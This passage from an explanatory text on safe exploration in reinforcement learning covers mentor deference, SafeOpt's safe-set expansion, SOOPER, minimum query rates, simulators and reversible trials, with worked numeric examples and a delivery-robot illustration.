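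Cohen, Catt and Hutter also leave exploration to a mentor, but in environments that can have infinitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more by watching. It measures this by how far its beliefs would move, on average, if the mentor acted for a while. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Its probability of deferring therefore goes to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

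The researchers tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. On average, it received more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's behaviour, but Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts by itself, because it chooses actions by expected reward and may generalise badly. It also expects to learn nothing from the mentor when all its models predict the same behaviour and results from the mentor.

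### Test at the edge of what is safe

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which lets an agent try an action that no mentor has taken if results from similar actions show that it is safe. The designers supply at least one safe action, a minimum acceptable score and a limit, L, on how quickly the score can change from one action to a similar one.

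One of the paper's applications is electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. As a simplified example, suppose the only setting is the strength of the current. The lowest strength is 10, the patient's comfort score must not fall below 0, and L is 0.1 per unit of strength. The agent expands its safe set like this:

1. Tests at strength 10 show that the score there is between 0.2 and 0.6.
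2. The score at strength 12 can be at most 0.2 lower than at 10, so it is at least 0. The agent adds every strength up to 12 to its safe set.
3. The agent looks for a safe strength whose result might extend the set. Strength 12 could score as high as 0.8, which would make everything up to 20 safe. It is also the strength whose score is most uncertain, so the agent tests it.
4. Repeated tests show that strength 12 scores at least 0.15. Strengths up to 13.5 are now safe, and the agent starts again from there.

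Like CQL and MOPO, SafeOpt uses worst-case estimates to decide which options the agent may take. But among those options, it favours the ones whose results are most uncertain, so it can correct an underestimate that a purely pessimistic agent would keep forever.

However, SafeOpt can't cross a gap between safe options. If strengths from 15 to 17 are painful and 20 would help the patient most, the agent never reaches 20. Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt finds nearly the best option it can reach safely. They also point out that no algorithm using the same information could show that any option beyond that reach is safe.

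A robot must also be able to recover from the state in which a test leaves it. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), the agent starts with a policy that can bring the system back to a target state from anywhere in a small region. For a self-driving car, the target might be the middle of the lane at a reasonable speed. The agent tries an action only if the worst predicted result is still inside the region, and among those actions it picks the one with the most uncertain result. As its model improves, the region grows. In a simulation, the agent's initial model of a pendulum had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, it could balance the pendulum from a much larger range of positions, and it never let the pendulum fall.

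These guarantees hold only if the agent's confidence intervals contain the true values. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a fixed interval width in the pendulum test because the width from their theory made learning slow. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) warn in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that most implementations of SafeOpt use a similar shortcut, which removes the guarantee. In the same group's 2024 paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with such a shortcut broke the safety limit.

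The correct formula requires an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown function, and Fiedler and colleagues say that engineers cannot reliably derive one from what they normally know. Their method needs only L and a bound on measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead deliberately overestimates the complexity, using data, and proves that the resulting method is safe with high probability.

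L can also be wrong. If comfort could in fact change by 0.3 per unit of strength, strength 12 might score −0.4, even though the agent had counted it as safe.

Newer methods are faster and handle harder tasks. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, simulated a rover on real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. Their agent enters a location only if it can get there and back safely. Its exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time and never broke the slope limit, while an earlier method took 10.73 seconds and broke it once. A single violation is too little to show that one method is safer. The agent also knew in advance where every move would take it, so the test left out errors such as slipping wheels.

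*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an agent that starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from offline training with MOPO. SOOPER has a budget for harm in each episode. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then handed control to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and 4 already used, it goes ahead if the estimate is 5 but hands over if the estimate is 7. Where its model is uncertain, SOOPER raises its estimate of harm. It also adds to the reward there to encourage exploration, whereas MOPO subtracts from it. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER earned about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout training.

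SOOPER measures uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, so a fall in disagreement like the one on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor would make it less cautious when it needs to be careful. Its guarantee limits the average harm per episode, not the chance of a particular accident, and assumes that each episode ends with a reset. Wendl and colleagues say that learning without resets is still an open problem.

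Even when all the assumptions hold, the safe zone eventually stops expanding. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves that its agent's safe zone and model improve together until they reach an equilibrium. The model may still be wrong about what lies outside the zone.

### Never stop asking

Most guarantees for deference allow the query rate to fall towards zero. This saves the mentor's time, but it also removes the data that could reveal remaining errors. Designers could make the agent defer on a fixed share of steps, chosen at random, however confident it is. Unlike distance-triggered queries, random queries would also cover situations that seem familiar.

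As an illustration, suppose the agent defers on 1 per cent of steps and an error shows up on one query in 200, perhaps because the mentor takes action B that often. The error then takes an average of 200 queries, or 20,000 steps, to show. The chance that it has appeared by step n is

1 − (1 − 0.01/200)ⁿ

which is 63 per cent after 20,000 steps. The table compares three query rates.

| Query rate | Average steps until the error shows | Steps for a 95% chance | Queries per million steps |
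|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 100,000 |

A higher query rate reveals the error sooner, but finding it takes 200 queries on average whatever the rate. The designers also have to continue the queries afterwards, since they can't know whether other errors remain.

One result may not be enough to make the agent switch actions. In the two-action example, it needed seven average results from B. At a query rate of 1 per cent, getting them takes about 140,000 steps, during which the agent loses about 42,000 in reward. Without queries, it would lose 0.3 per step forever.

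An agent that defers less and less often can miss an error altogether. Suppose it defers at step t with probability 1/t, and the error is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of times it ever defers at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter make the same point about agents that explore at random less and less often. An agent that defers at a constant rate of 1 per cent would eventually catch the error, but it would take 100 of those steps on average, and the hundredth comes at about step 10³⁰.

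If the mentor agrees with the agent on 1,000 random queries in a row, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that the two would disagree on less than about 0.3 per cent of steps. But the mentor and the agent may agree because they share a mistake.

### Practise where mistakes don't count

An agent can try anything in a simulator without doing harm. Unlike MOPO's learned models, a simulator that engineers build from maps, physics or other people's experience may include facts missing from the agent's own records. The delivery robot can learn about the drop on its side path without falling, provided the engineers' map shows it. If the map leaves the drop out, the simulated robot arrives safely every time, and practice only makes the robot more confident that the path is safe. Kosoy developed delegative learning for tasks such as surgery and rescue, assuming that a simulation can't reflect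 every detail of the physical world.

A reversible trial takes place in the real world, so it doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy. The robot could carry an empty box down the back lane and see whether the box arrives undamaged. But the agent has to know beforehand that it can recover from the trial, which is a prediction it can't test without taking the risk. Using an empty box protects the customer's parcel, but the robot could still fall down the drop on the side path. Some harm also appears only after the trial is over, as when a drug causes damage a year after the patient stops taking it.

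Someone who already knows which mistakes are recoverable can set the boundaries. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this to parents who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. The parents hope that by the time the child leaves home, it will have learned enough to judge which unknown risks are too dangerous to investigate.

### Which errors can each method expose?

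| Method | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring in order to learn | Errors about actions the mentor sometimes takes | The results of actions the mentor never takes | A safe mentor, and a true hypothesis among the agent's |
| Safe-set exploration | Errors about untried actions that resemble tested ones | Anything beyond an unsafe gap | A safe starting point and a correct limit on how fast risk can change |
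| Minimum query rate | Differences from the mentor, even where the agent is confident | Mistakes the mentor shares, and very rare errors | A safe mentor who stays available |
| Simulator | Errors about anything its builders got right | Faults that the simulator shares with the agent's model | Knowledge from outside the agent's records |
| Reversible trial | Errors about any action the agent can undo | Delayed or permanent effects | A correct prediction that the agent can recover |

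The delivery robot won't learn from either kind of deference that the back lane is better, because its mentor always takes the road. It might learn this from a trip with an empty box, or from safe-set exploration if the lane is similar enough to the road for the robot to show that the lane is safe. The side path is harder to learn about, because the robot can't survive a direct test. It needs a map that shows the drop, or it needs to treat a mentor's refusal to go that way as a warning.
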